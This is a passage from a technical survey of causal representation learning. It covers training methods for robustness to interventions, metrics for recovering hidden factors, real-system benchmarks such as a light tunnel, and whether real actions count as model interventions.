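|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares, 1% interventional data | 0.338 | 0.328 | 0.33 | 0.77 |
| Least squares, 50% interventional data | 0.467 | 0.133 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| X_A only | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

With 1% interventional data, the learner relies on the two features almost equally. The weight on X_B is (1 − β)/(4 − (1 − β)²), where β is the interventional fraction of the training data, so the weight reaches zero only when all the data are interventional. Sreekumar and Boddeti prove that this condition also holds for their general linear model, with arbitrary coefficients and variances.

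The robust predictor in the last row has a higher passive error, 0.50 instead of 0.33. Its average error is lower than that of the predictor in the first row only if more than about 38% of the cases it meets in use are under intervention. For someone who expects fewer interventions than that and cares only about average error, keeping the shortcut is better. The case for the robust predictor is strongest when nobody knows how common interventions will be, or when errors under intervention are especially harmful.

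### A penalty on dependence

A perfect intervention on B makes it independent of its parents. If the representation of A contained information only about A, and that of B only about B, the two representations would also be independent in interventional data. Sreekumar and Boddeti's method, RepLIn, adds this requirement to training. It minimises

L_pred + λ_dep · L_dep + λ_self · L_self,

where L_pred is the ordinary prediction loss and the two λs are weights that the experimenter chooses. L_dep measures the dependence between the representation of the intervened factor and those of its parents, and RepLIn computes it only on interventional samples. In passive data A and B really are dependent, so accurate representations of them should be dependent too.

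A representation that ignored the data altogether would make L_dep zero. L_self discourages this by rewarding dependence between each representation and the factor it stands for, on all samples. For one parent A and one child B it is

L_self = 1 − ¼·[NHSIC(F_A, A) + NHSIC(F_B, B)],

where F_A and F_B are the representations.

NHSIC is a normalised form of the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which Gretton, Bousquet and colleagues (2005) introduced in *Measuring Statistical Dependence with Hilbert-Schmidt Norms*. It checks whether samples that are similar in one respect also tend to be similar in another. Take n samples and a kernel, which is a function that scores the similarity of two samples. The Gaussian kernel, for instance, gives 1 for identical samples and almost 0 for distant ones. Let K be the n-by-n table of similarities between the samples' representations of A, and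 L the same table for B. Then

HSIC = tr(K·H·L·H)/n²,

where tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix, and H subtracts averages from the rows and columns of the tables. The usual normalisation divides HSIC(F_A, F_B) by the square root of HSIC(F_A, F_A) · HSIC(F_B, F_B), so that the result lies between 0 and 1.

With unlimited data and a Gaussian kernel, HSIC is zero exactly when the two variables are independent, as Behnam and Wang (2026) explain in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*. With a linear kernel, which measures the similarity of two numbers by their product, HSIC equals the squared covariance. Let F_A be −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let F_B be its square. Their covariance is zero although F_A determines F_B, so a penalty with a linear kernel would miss the dependence. *Directly Optimizing Mean Demographic Parity for Nonlinear Regression* (2026) notes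 this limitation in work on fairness, where similar penalties keep predictions independent of attributes such as sex. RepLIn uses linear kernels in L_self, but the error is harmless there because linear dependence is a lower estimate of total dependence, and L_self only has to increase dependence.

### How much interventional data is enough

Independence alone does not determine the right representations. In the linear example, let F_A and F_B each be a weighted sum of X_A and X_B. Under intervention, X_A and X_B are independent and have equal variances, so three quite different choices of weights give F_A and F_B zero covariance. The table shows the lowest training error possible with each choice when 1% of the data is interventional.

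| F_A | F_B | Error for A | Error for B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X_A | X_B | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| X_B | X_A | 0.51 | 0.51 | 1.02 |
| X_A + X_B | X_A − X_B | 0.34 | 1.00 | 1.34 |

The last choice is excellent for A, but X_A − X_B cancels B out of the passive data, leaving only noise from which to predict B. Ruling out this choice therefore requires the prediction loss for B, even if the experimenter only wants to predict A. The swapped choice in the middle row is harder to rule out. It would tie with the correct choice without interventional data, and with 1% interventional data the difference is only 0.02.

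Sreekumar and Boddeti give a sufficient condition for the correct choice to have a lower training error than the swapped one. Let w be the coefficient in B = w·A, and a the coefficient of A in its own feature. Write V_A for the variance of A, V_B for the variance of B under intervention, and V_U for the variance of the noise in A's feature. The share β of interventional data should satisfy both

β ≥ 1 − 1/|w|

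β ≥ min{ V_A/(2·V_B + V_A), V_U/(a²·w²·V_A) }.

In the example every quantity is 1, so the condition requires at least a third of the data to be interventional. This is much stricter than necessary here, because the exact difference in training error between the two choices is 1 − (1 − β)², which is positive for any β above zero. Sreekumar and Boddeti also compared the two errors in 5,000 randomly chosen linear models. On average, the correct choice had the lower error at every share of interventional data, but the gap closed as the share approached zero.

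This analysis assumes that training makes the dependence exactly zero, but in practice the result depends on the weights λ_dep and λ_self. Sreekumar and Boddeti tried 27,748 combinations on a larger linear problem, in which a fully robust predictor would have an interventional error of 0.25. Raising λ_dep a thousandfold while keeping λ_self small lowered the interventional error only from 1.89 to 1.76. The best combination reached 0.4. Setting λ_self too high raised the error again, although the representations stayed almost independent. Low dependence therefore doesn't guarantee a good predictor, and the weights need tuning on held-out interventional data.

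### Results on synthetic data

On Windmill, Sreekumar and Boddeti compared RepLIn with ordinary training and several methods designed for shifts between training and test data. They also tested both RepLIn and ordinary training with resampling added. Resampling repeats scarce kinds of sample so that they count for more. The table gives the accuracy on A under intervention, in per cent, averaged over five random seeds.

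| Method | 50% interventional | 10% | 5% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 76.9 | 62.8 | 59.5 | 60.2 |
| Ordinary training, resampled | 73.7 | 73.6 | 71.0 | 70.2 |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 78.2 | 78.6 | 76.3 | 71.8 |
| Group DRO | 80.1 | 80.4 | 77.4 | 71.9 |
| Fish | 77.2 | 78.2 | 76.4 | 73.9 |
| RepLIn | 87.9 | 83.2 | 73.6 | 67.5 |
| RepLIn, resampled | 88.5 | 87.9 | 86.4 | 78.4 |

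Resampled RepLIn was the best method at every share of interventional data. With 1% interventional data, plain RepLIn did worse than resampled ordinary training and five of the specialised methods, so Sreekumar and Boddeti's statement that RepLIn beats every baseline at every share holds only for the resampled version. Some of RepLIn's advantage may also come from its larger representation, which on this dataset had two numbers for each factor, compared with one in ordinary training.

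When half the data were interventional, Group DRO, which trains a predictor to reduce error on the group of samples where error is highest, had the smallest gap between passive accuracy (82.0%) and interventional accuracy (80.1%). RepLIn had a larger gap but was more accurate on both kinds of data, at 95.2% and 87.9% respectively. A small gap is therefore a poor goal in itself, since a predictor that is inaccurate on both kinds of data can also have one.

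A second synthetic test used five yes-or-no factors: two causes, A and B, and three effects computed from them by logical rules such as "A or B". The experimenters intervened on each effect separately and measured accuracy on A and B. When half the data was interventional, RepLIn was 7 to 16 percentage points more accurate than ordinary training with resampling. When 10% was interventional, RepLIn was less accurate in five of the six comparisons, though mostly by less than two points. Sreekumar and Boddeti recommend the method especially for cases with very few interventional samples, but this test does not support that recommendation.

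### Results on faces and comments

For a test on real images, Sreekumar and Boddeti used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs labeled for attributes such as smiling and gender. They imposed a causal relation from smiling to gender by choosing how to sample the photographs. For each passive sample, they drew a value for smiling, then drew gender with a probability that depended on smiling, and picked a photograph with matching labels. For interventional samples, they drew gender independently. The causal relation exists only in the sampling program, and nobody altered anything in the photographed scenes. Picking a photograph by gender also selects for features correlated with gender, such as hair, which the program doesn't control.

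The table compares the accuracy, in per cent, of the resampled versions of both methods.

| Interventional share | Ordinary, passive | RepLIn, passive | Ordinary, interventional | RepLIn, interventional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.4 | 86.0 | 81.1 | 82.0 |
| 20% | 90.9 | 86.9 | 79.1 | 80.7 |
| 5% | 91.8 | 89.8 | 73.4 | 75.8 |

RepLIn was 0.9 to 2.4 points more accurate under intervention at every share, but 2.0 to 5.4 points less accurate on passive data. Sreekumar and Boddeti's main measure is the relative drop in accuracy from passive to interventional data, which favors RepLIn because lower accuracy on passive data also reduces the drop. At a share of 50%, RepLIn narrowed the gap by 6.2 points, of which 5.4 came from lower accuracy on passive data.

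The text experiment used CivilComments, a dataset of online comments labeled for toxicity and for the groups they mention. In the simulated passive data, a comment was toxic exactly when it had the label "female". In the interventional data, toxicity was independent of that label. Here the intervention is on toxicity, the factor to predict, and the misleading cue is its parent. Under intervention, RepLIn gained 0.8 points when half the data was interventional and 0.5 points when 30% was. At 10% or less, the two methods were within 0.2 points, while RepLIn lost between 0.6 and 2.1 points on passive data. These results give little reason to prefer RepLIn for this task.

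### Using only environment labels

RepLIn needs to know the target of each intervention and the target's parents. Many methods use less, and treat interventional data as just another environment. The best known is invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Martin Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019. It looks for a representation Φ on which one and the same classifier w is the best possible in every environment:

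minimise Σ_e R_e(w ∘ Φ), subject to w minimising R_e(w ∘ Φ) in each environment e,

where R_e is the average loss in environment e. Solving this exactly is impractical. A common approximation, IRMv1, multiplies the predictor's output by a number that it fixes at 1, and penalises the predictor if a slightly different number would reduce the loss in any environment.

IRMv1 solves the linear example. The least-squares predictor trained with 1% interventional data has a best multiplier of 1.00 in passive data but 0.76 under intervention, so IRMv1 penalizes its use of the shortcut. The predictor ½·X_A has a best multiplier of 1 in both, a property it shares only with the predictor that always outputs zero. The learner finds ½·X_A without being given the information that B was intervened on or that A causes B.

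This success depends on the relation between A and its feature X_A staying the same. If the intervention raises the variance of A to 4, the best multiplier for ½·X_A becomes 1.6, and IRMv1 penalises a feature that contains no shortcut. IRMv1 can also fail when the intervention leaves A unchanged. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) show in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that it can miss the intended invariance even on very simple problems and do worse than ordinary training. They also found it extremely sensitive to the particular sample, which matters when an experimenter has only a few hundred interventional data points. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) constructs a nonlinear predictor that behaves like the ideal invariant predictor on almost all the training data but like an ordinarily trained one on most of the test data.

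*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) reports more favourable results for IRM. The researchers planted shortcuts in three text datasets, using three mechanisms for each. In one, an inserted word agreed with the correct label 70% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other, and never in the test data. On the test data, IRM beat ordinary training in all nine combinations, by 6.9 to 58.1 points, but it scored 2.2 to 11.7 points lower on data like the training set. The test was harsher on ordinary training than a do-intervention would be, because it reversed the shortcut's correlation with the label instead of removing it.

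The environments must differ in how strongly the shortcut predicts the label. An intervention that makes B independent of A creates such a difference by design. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* that without such differences, even unlimited data can leave the right features undetermined, and they argue that a few diverse environments can help more than many similar ones. They also construct cases where the data determine the right features but, under a standard kind of hardness assumption, no fast algorithm can find them.

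Knowing the graph also makes it possible to choose the right constraint. Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma (2022) prove in *Modeling the Data-Generating Process is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* that no single independence constraint works for every kind of shift. The representation should be independent of the misleading attribute among samples with the same label if the label causes the attribute, but independent of it overall if a hidden common cause links the attribute and the label. On handwritten digits whose colour and rotation both shifted, a method that chose its constraints from the graph scored 54.1%, against 39.6% for IRM and 25.2% for ordinary training.

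By this rule, a learner could look for a good representation of A in passive data by making it independent of B among samples with the same A. This fails in the linear example because B never varies once A is fixed, so every representation satisfies the constraint. B varies independently of A only in the interventional samples. Resampling gives those samples more weight, but *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness* (Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues, 2024) shows that balancing a dataset often fails to remove the unwanted dependence from the causal graph, and can interfere with penalties like RepLIn's. On Windmill, resampling and RepLIn's penalty worked well together.

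## Testing whether the hidden factors were recovered

When every image has labels, as in the previous section, an experimenter can score a predictor by counting its errors. Hidden factors are harder to score because many of the theorems do not determine their order or scale. Researchers therefore usually test on data whose true factors they know but withhold from the learner, and they use scores that ignore order, scale or both.

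### Three scores

The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) from the earlier sections averages the correlations, ignoring their signs, over the best one-to-one pairing of true factors with the encoder's outputs:

MCC = max_π (1/d) · Σ_j |corr(z_j, ẑ_π(j))|.

Suppose ẑ1 has a correlation of 0.1 with z1 and 0.8 with z2, while ẑ2 has a correlation of 0.9 with z1 and 0.3 with z2. Pairing them in order gives an average of 0.2, and pairing them crosswise gives 0.85. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) is the average for the best pairing, so here it is 0.85. As *ICE-BeeM* (2020) points out, without the search for the best pairing, two perfectly recovered independent factors would score zero if the model returned them in the wrong order. Because chance correlations can inflate the score of the best pairing, *Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing*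 chooses the pairing on half the samples and computes the score on the other half.

The R² score is the share of a factor z's variance that a regression on the outputs explains, 1 − Var(error)/Var(z). If a factor has variance 4 and the regression's errors have variance 1, R² is 0.75. R² can be negative if a regression fitted on one dataset predicts another dataset less accurately than guessing the mean would.

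MCC and R² can differ for the same outputs. In the rotated pair from the first section, each output has a correlation of 0.71 with each factor, so the MCC is 0.71 even though both outputs mix the factors equally. R² is 1 because a weighted sum of the outputs gives back each factor exactly. Ahuja and colleagues therefore used R² to check their first stage, which recovers the factors only up to an affine map, and MCC to check the second. MCC can also be too low. If an output is the cube of a normally distributed factor, the correlation is only 0.77, although many theorems allow this kind of stretching. Correlating ranks instead of values gives 1. In their experiments, von Kügelgen and colleagues found that the two versions of MCC gave almost identical results.

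The structural Hamming distance (SHD) counts the arrows on which the learned graph and the true one differ. Suppose that in the running example a learner reverses the arrow from Z3 to Z4, misses the one from Z1 to Z5 and adds one from Z2 to Z5. The missing and added arrows are one error each. The reversed arrow counts as two errors in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (Gamella, Bing and Runge, 2025), for an SHD of four, and as one in other papers, for an SHD of three. If the MCC is low, the SHD means little under either convention, because the arrows then join outputs that don't correspond to single factors.

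### When correlated factors raise the score

In the running example, Z1 and Z2 have a correlation of 0.89. The table compares three encoders on passive data and on data from a perfect intervention that draws Z2 from N(0, 1). R² is the average over the two factors, with the regression fitted separately to each dataset.

| Encoder's outputs | MCC, passive | R², passive | MCC, interventional | R², interventional |
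|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z1 and Z2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Z1 and Z1 + Z2 | 0.995 | 1 | 0.85 | 1 |
| Z1 and Z1 again | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The last encoder has lost Z2 completely but still gets an MCC of 0.95 on passive data. Testing on more held-out passive images would not reveal the error, since the factors have the same correlation there. The intervention reveals it by removing that correlation. The error is even clearer if we keep the regression fitted to the passive data, which predicts Z2 as 2·Z1 and has an R² of −4 for Z2 under the intervention.

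The test interventions should differ from those used in training, because a flexible encoder can satisfy the constancy constraint at the values used in training and still mix factors at other values (see the section on do-interventions). The test interventions should also cover a range of values, because correlation with the target is undefined when the target is constant.

Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) studied these problems systematically in *Who Guards the Guardians?*. They constructed the outputs by formula instead of training an encoder, so any misleading score had to come from the metric. When the factors were strongly correlated, MCC reached 0.97 even though the outputs still mixed them. MCC also rose when there were many more outputs than factors, because a larger pool contains better matches. Even random outputs score roughly √(2·ln(m)/n), where m is the number of outputs and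 n the number of samples. For 1,000 outputs and 100 samples, that is 0.37.

R² performed better in these tests, but it can't distinguish separated factors from mixed ones. None of the metrics reliably showed whether a missing factor mattered. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a circuit described by temperature, resistance, current and voltage. Temperature determines the resistance, and resistance and current together determine the voltage, so an encoder that returns only temperature and current loses no information.

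Another way to deal with correlated factors is to test for conditional independence. Yao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?*, test whether each output is independent of each factor once the other factors are fixed. The output Z1 + Z2 still varies with Z1 when Z2 is fixed, so with enough samples this test reveals the mixing even in passive data. Their score, T-MEX, counts the test results that differ from what the method's theory predicts, so lower is better. Like MCC, it requires the true factors.

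### The light tunnel

Most tests of these methods use synthetic data that their inventors generated to fit the methods' assumptions. Gamella and colleagues wanted a real system simple enough that a generally useful method ought to work on it. Their light tunnel is a closed chamber with a lamp at one end, a camera at the other and two rotating polarising filters in between. A computer sets the five hidden factors: the brightness of the lamp's red, green and blue LEDs, and the angles of the two filters. The outputs are camera images and sensor readings.

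The physics is well understood. Pixel brightness is roughly proportional to the LED settings, except where the centre of the image is overexposed. The filters scale the light by a factor that depends mainly on cos²(θ1 − θ2), so turning one filter 60 degrees away from the other cuts the light to about a quarter. Reflections from the filters' frames form a ring at the edge of the image, which shows the angle of each filter separately. A small network trained with labels predicted the five inputs from new images with an R² of 0.976, so the images contain the information needed to recover them.

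They tested one method from each of three families. For the contrastive method from *Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing*, they drew the inputs from a linear SCM with normal noise, as the method's theorem requires. They recorded 10,000 images without an intervention and 10,000 for each of five interventions, each of which shifted the mean of one input. They used 80% of the 60,000 images for training. They gave CITRIS, which learns from sequences, 80,000 time steps and a record of the intervention targets. To separate the effects of the real optics from other problems, they also ran each method on a deterministic simulation of the tunnel with the same inputs.

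| Method and score | Real data | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive: MCC | 0.285 | 0.891 |
| Contrastive: SHD | 7.6 | 2.0 |
| CITRIS: average R² for each factor from its own outputs | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| CITRIS: highest R² for a factor from the wrong outputs | 0.62 | 0.64 |

The figures are averages over five random starts. An encoder that only rotated five independent factors of equal variance would have an MCC of at least 0.45, so the contrastive method's 0.285 suggests that it lost information about the inputs as well as mixing them. On real data it also produced very different graphs from one start to the next. For the SHD, Gamella and colleagues kept as many arrows as the true graph has, which requires knowing that graph. Under this rule, an SHD of 2 means one reversed arrow, or one missing and one added.

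The third method, multiview learning, receives several kinds of measurement of the same event and should keep only the factors they share. When the researchers paired the images with sensors that respond only to the lamp, the method recovered the colours fairly well. The best R² values in their search over settings were about 0.8 for red, 0.7 for green and 0.9 for blue. The R² for the second filter's angle, which the method should have discarded, was often about 0.6. This does not prove that the encoder kept the angle, because the SCM had made the inputs correlated.

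When the images were paired with a sensor that measures one filter's angle directly, the method failed to recover that angle, with a typical R² between 0.3 and 0.5. The sensor's encoder had learned the angle, but the image encoder had not. The results on simulated data were similar.

### Noise, fragile code or bad settings

Gamella and colleagues attribute the contrastive method's failure on real data to noise. The lamp flickers 2,000 times a second, the camera adds its own noise, and the filter angles change the relative strength of both. The same inputs therefore never produce exactly the same image, but the method assumes they do. It has to detect shifts in the hidden factors by telling environments apart, and noise can hide those shifts.

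The comparison supports this explanation but does not isolate noise as the cause, because the simulated images differ from the real ones in more than noise. The simulator is a neural network, and it also smooths out some of the fine detail in the ring of reflections. Adding realistic noise to the simulated images, or averaging repeated photographs taken at the same settings, would test the explanation more directly.

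CITRIS and the multiview method did about as badly without noise, so noise can't be the main reason for these two failures. The theory behind CITRIS also allows for noisy observations. The multiview method's image encoder has the capacity to represent the filter angles, since the same encoder predicted them with an R² of 0.993 when trained with labels. The multiview method's difficulty must lie in the training objective, the optimisation, or the amount of data.

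Poor settings are a less likely explanation. For the contrastive method, 54 combinations of settings gave recovery scores between 0.18 and 0.36. No combination made CITRIS recover the factors either. But the search covered only a few settings, and other choices had large effects. The contrastive method failed in early trials when the noise in the SCM did not have mean zero, and a deeper image encoder helped. Gamella and colleagues needed advice from the inventors of two of the methods to get those methods running. They first repeated synthetic experiments from the original papers, which makes a simple bug less likely, but they do not claim to have excluded every architecture or training problem.

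The paper also states limits on what the experiment can show. Software generated the causal relations among the inputs, so the tunnel tests assumptions about the mixing function, not about how causes work in nature. A method that succeeds here may not work elsewhere, but failure on such a simple system is a bad sign. The paper tests one method from each family, chosen partly because code was available, so the results don't show that every method that uses interventional data would fail.

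No published method appears to recover all five inputs from the tunnel's images yet. *CIDER-FM* (2026) uses the same dataset for a different problem. It predicts how the red setting affects a light sensor when the filter angles are hidden, but it receives the LED settings and sensor readings as named variables.

### More realistic scenes and repeated runs

The simulated scenes in *CausalVerse* are much more complex than the tunnel but have no sensor noise. The paper tests four methods on images of a ball on a slope, a cylinder compressing a spring, and light refracting. The table gives averages over the three scenes, with a network trained on the true factors for comparison.

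| Method | MCC | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with labels | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Sufficient Change | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Contrastive learning | 0.43 | 0.97 |
| Multiview | 0.40 | 0.84 |
| Mechanism Sparsity | 0.26 | 0.32 |

Three of the methods captured most of the information but left the factors mixed. The test did not meet all the methods' assumptions, and the contrastive and multiview methods are guaranteed only to recover groups of factors, so a low MCC does not contradict their theory. Sufficient Change relies on differences between environments and needs more than the four views in the test. When the researchers generated 40,040 new images of the spring with enough views, Sufficient Change's MCC clearly improved. On two video scenes, none of the five methods tested had an MCC above 0.26.

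Published scores may also be hard to reproduce. In *Causal Representation Learning on High-Dimensional Data*, Sadeghi and Abd Almageed (2026) tested CausalVAE, a 2021 variational autoencoder that models causal relations among its factors. They ran its public code ten times on each of two datasets and measured the maximal information coefficient (MIC), which detects both linear and nonlinear dependence between a factor and an output.

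| Dataset | MIC in the original paper | Ten new runs | Best five of the ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 95.1 ± 2.4 | 69.1 ± 21.7 | 81.2 ± 5.9 |
| Flow Noise | 72.1 ± 1.3 | 57.3 ± 26.6 | 74.1 ± 1.0 |

On Flow Noise, the original figure is close to the average of the best five runs, so selecting good runs could account for it. On Pendulum, even the best five fall 14 points short of the original figure. The public code omits the experiments on face photographs, so nobody can check those in the same way. Papers also differ in how many of these photographs they use for training, from 20,000 to over 200,000, and often don't specify which ones.

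How a paper pairs a model's outputs with the hidden factors can affect the score as much as the method does. Sadeghi and Abd Almageed obtained MIC values from 13% to 67% for one model with four outputs by changing only the pairing.

One proposal is to combine all the metrics into a single score, the area of a chart. It compares a model's different abilities to a car's tyres, since one flat tyre is enough to stop the car. But under the proposed formula, the normalised area is the average of the metrics, so a good result on one can make up for a failure on another. In the example given, CausalVAE had by far the highest MIC and the worst reconstruction of the three models. Neither result can be seen from its combined score of 0.534, against 0.586 and 0.590 for the others. Separate scores are more useful to someone who needs to know whether a model has recovered the factors.

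### Testing without the true factors

Outside benchmarks, the true factors are usually unknown, and none of the scores above can be computed directly. An experimenter can still look for signs of failure:

1. Before training, set aside a fresh passive dataset and several interventional ones. These should include target values, or kinds of intervention, that do not appear in the training data.

2. Try the method on simulated data with known factors, made as similar to the real data as possible. Photograph the same scene repeatedly to estimate the noise, and add that noise to the simulation. A method that fails here is unlikely to work on the real data.

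3. Train on the real data from at least five random starts, and discard runs that reconstruct the images badly. In *Score-based Causal Representation Learning* (2024), a run with good reconstruction had an MCC of 0.98, and one whose training had not converged had 0.49. If the method gives likelihoods, choose among the remaining runs by their likelihood on held-out data, as von Kügelgen and colleagues recommend.

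4. Compare the runs with each other. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) describes computing the MCC between the outputs of two runs when the truth is unknown. This should be done on interventional data. If one run returns Z1 and Z2 and another returns Z1 and Z1 + Z2, their agreement is 0.995 on passive data but 0.85 when Z2 is random. Agreement is still not proof, because all the runs may make the same mistake.

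5. Check the held-out interventions against the learned causal model. After a do-intervention, the output that stands for the target should be constant. After a perfect intervention with random values, it should be independent of the outputs that stand for non-descendants, and their joint distribution should match the fresh passive data. An encoder that returns Z1 + Z2 in place of Z2 fails this test, because that output still has a correlation of 0.71 with Z1.

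6. Shuffle the environment labels and train again. If the results of steps 4 and 5 hardly change, the method has learned little from the interventions. Von Kügelgen and colleagues made a similar comparison by fitting models with the wrong graph or the wrong targets and checking whether the correct model had a higher likelihood.

7. If anyone can measure the suspected factors directly, label a few hundred images, including some from the held-out interventions. MCC, R² and T-MEX can then be computed for those factors. With five outputs and 300 labelled images, random outputs would have an MCC of only about 0.1, so even a small sample can reveal a failure as severe as the one in the light tunnel.

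## Deciding whether a real action is the intervention in the model

To check a learned model against held-out interventions, a researcher needs to know which intervention produced each dataset. In a simulator, the researcher knows this because they wrote the code that replaces an equation. Outside a simulator, researchers perform actions, such as running a motor, prescribing a diet or editing a gene, and have to decide which intervention in the model each action corresponds to. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) shows that a natural way of deciding this makes a causal model impossible to refute.

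### A prediction that cannot fail

Their paper opens with a dialogue. Omar has measured two quantities, A and B, which are jointly normal with mean 0. A has variance 1, B has variance 2, and their covariance is 1. Sofia is sure that A causes B. She asks Omar to set B to 5 and predicts that A will keep its old distribution, N(0, 1).

Omar's first attempt fails to hold B at 5, so it doesn't count. His second attempt holds B at 5, but A is now 1 every time. This seems to refute Sofia's claim, but she replies that Omar must have intervened on A as well, and asks him not to change A's distribution. On the third attempt, B is 5 and A follows N(0, 1), so Sofia concludes that she was right.

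By then Sofia's prediction is only that if Omar holds B at 5 without changing the distribution of A, the distribution of A will not change. That is true whichever variable causes the other. Suppose Omar believes that B causes A. In his model, A equals ½·B plus noise with variance ½, so do(B = 5) should give A the distribution N(2.5, 0.5). He can dismiss the third attempt as Sofia dismissed the second, by saying that the action must have disturbed the mechanism for A. Because both can always make this argument, no experiment can force either of them to give up their model.

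Sofia uses the mathematical definition of an intervention to test whether an action counts as one. An action counts as do(B = 5) only if it sets B to 5, leaves every other mechanism unchanged and creates no dependence that the graph excludes. These conditions hold exactly when the observed distribution equals the predicted one. Jørgensen and colleagues call this reading circular, and prove that under it every model that fits the passive data also passes every interventional test. The two models of Z1 and Z5 from the first section, whose arrows point in opposite directions, would both pass.

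### Four reasonable requirements

Finding a better rule is harder than it looks. Jørgensen and colleagues list four requirements that a rule for matching actions to interventions might meet, which we can call matching, uniqueness, stability and independence:

- Matching: if an action produces the distribution that the model predicts for some intervention, the action counts as that intervention.
- Uniqueness: one action cannot count as two interventions with different predicted distributions.
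- Stability: whether an action counts as a given intervention does not depend on which other interventions the researcher is considering.
- Independence: if an action creates a dependence that the graph excludes, it does not count as any intervention.

They prove that any rule meeting all four is the circular one, at least for actions that change the data at all.

Together, the independence, matching, stability and uniqueness requirements imply that an action can never count as an intervention whose prediction fails. If an action counts as some intervention d, its result is compatible with the graph by independence. We can then construct an intervention b that reproduces the result exactly, by changing as many mechanisms as necessary. Once we add b to the interventions under consideration, the action counts as b by matching and still counts as d by stability. Uniqueness then requires b and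 d to have the same predicted distribution, so the prediction for d was correct.

### Readings that allow a model to fail

Avoiding this circularity means giving up at least one requirement, and research on cholesterol shows what can go wrong. According to *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (2017), researchers once treated total cholesterol as an important cause of heart disease and ran trials of diets that raised or lowered it. The trials seemed to conflict because total cholesterol combines low-density lipoprotein (LDL), which is harmful, with high-density lipoprotein (HDL), which is protective, and diets can change the total through either one.

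Jørgensen and colleagues model this in simplified form. LDL and HDL are independent with variance 1, and a score for heart disease equals 2·LDL − HDL plus noise. In passive data, each extra unit of total cholesterol is associated with an extra half unit of the disease score. A diet that raises LDL by 1 raises the total by 1 and the disease score by 2, four times the predicted ½. A diet that raises HDL by 1 also raises the total by 1 but lowers the disease score by 1.

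Under the circular reading, neither diet refutes the model in which total cholesterol causes heart disease, because a defender of the model can reply that the diet must also have changed the mechanism for heart disease. The model can fail if its defender agrees to interpret actions only as perfect interventions. The LDL diet then counts as an intervention on total cholesterol, and the model's prediction is wrong.

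The table lists this reading and the alternatives.

| Reading | Requirement it gives up | What can refute a model | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only perfect interventions count | Matching | An action that cuts one target off from its parents and changes another target without doing so | Such actions are hard to rule out, so sensible models may fail |
| Check the target and ignore changes elsewhere | Uniqueness | An action that changes several mechanisms | Such actions are also hard to rule out |
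| Only the simplest action that sets the target counts | Matching and uniqueness | A wrong prediction for the simplest action | Someone must define "simplest" without using the model |
| Use an exact match if there is one, and otherwise the first suitable intervention on a ranked list | Stability | A wrong prediction from the ranked list | The ranking is arbitrary |
| Allow actions to create new dependences | Independence | An action that creates a dependence the graph excludes | A model with an arrow between every two variables cannot fail |

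The argument for simplicity uses an imagined study of smoking. A researcher pays inactive people to smoke a pack of cigarettes over a week and measures their heart health. If the participants also take up strenuous exercise to compensate, the study no longer measures the effect of smoking. The researcher can't fix this by asking them to keep everything else the same, because smokers need to carry a lighter and take breaks, and their heart health is supposed to change. Smoking plus an exercise programme seems to be the wrong action because the participants could simply smoke without starting the programme.

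But judgments of simplicity can differ. In another example, a player moves to one of six positions, three on the left and three on the right. Two of the left-hand positions win and one loses. A model fitted to random play predicts that going left wins two times out of three. If the simplest way to go left is to pick a left-hand position at random, the prediction is correct. If the simplest way is the one that takes the fewest steps, the player always ends up at the losing position, which refutes the model.

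The circular reading does no harm for artificial neural networks, which are unusual in this respect. A network's wiring is itself a causal graph that engineers have built, so there is no real dispute about what it means to set one neuron's activation. The meaning is ambiguous again for higher-level variables. Jørgensen and colleagues give the example of making a language model more honest, which developers could attempt with several training methods. There is no established convention for deciding whether these are the same intervention.

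### Correct factors and a wrong prediction

The same problem affects learned representations, even those that recover the right factors. Jørgensen and colleagues give an example with two hidden factors, A and B, and three actions. Both factors are normal with variance 1 throughout.

| Action | Mean of A | Mean of B | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | ½ |
| a1 | 1 | ½ | ½ |
| a2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
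| a3 | 1 | 1 | ½ |

In the model that generates the passive data, A causes B, with B equal to ½·A plus noise. Action a1 raises A by 1, which raises B by ½. Action a2 is a perfect intervention on B. A learner receives a linear mixture of A and B from passive data, a1 and a2, along with the information that each action is a perfect intervention on one factor. Jørgensen and colleagues cite a theorem by Squires and colleagues for recovering the factors up to order and scale. Strictly, that theorem uses covariances, which a1 does not change, but here the means provide the missing information. Up to scale, A is the only combination of the recorded data whose mean stays the same under a2, and B is the only one uncorrelated with A under a2.

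Now someone takes action a3. Like a1, it gives A the distribution N(1, 1), so under either of the first two readings in the table above it counts as the same intervention on A. The learned model predicts a mean of ½ for B, but the actual mean is 1 because a3 also raises B directly. The learner's factors and graph are both correct, and its MCC would be 100, yet it mispredicts the effect of an action that was available all along.

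The identifiability theorem is still valid, but its assumptions concern only the environments in the training data. Predicting the effects of actions requires assumptions about every possible action. If each possible action changes a single mechanism, the learned model predicts correctly under the reading that checks only the target. The remaining ambiguity is then harmless, because a model that uses the cube of A predicts the effects of interventions on the cube equally well. Jørgensen and colleagues see no sense in which A itself is the truer causal variable.

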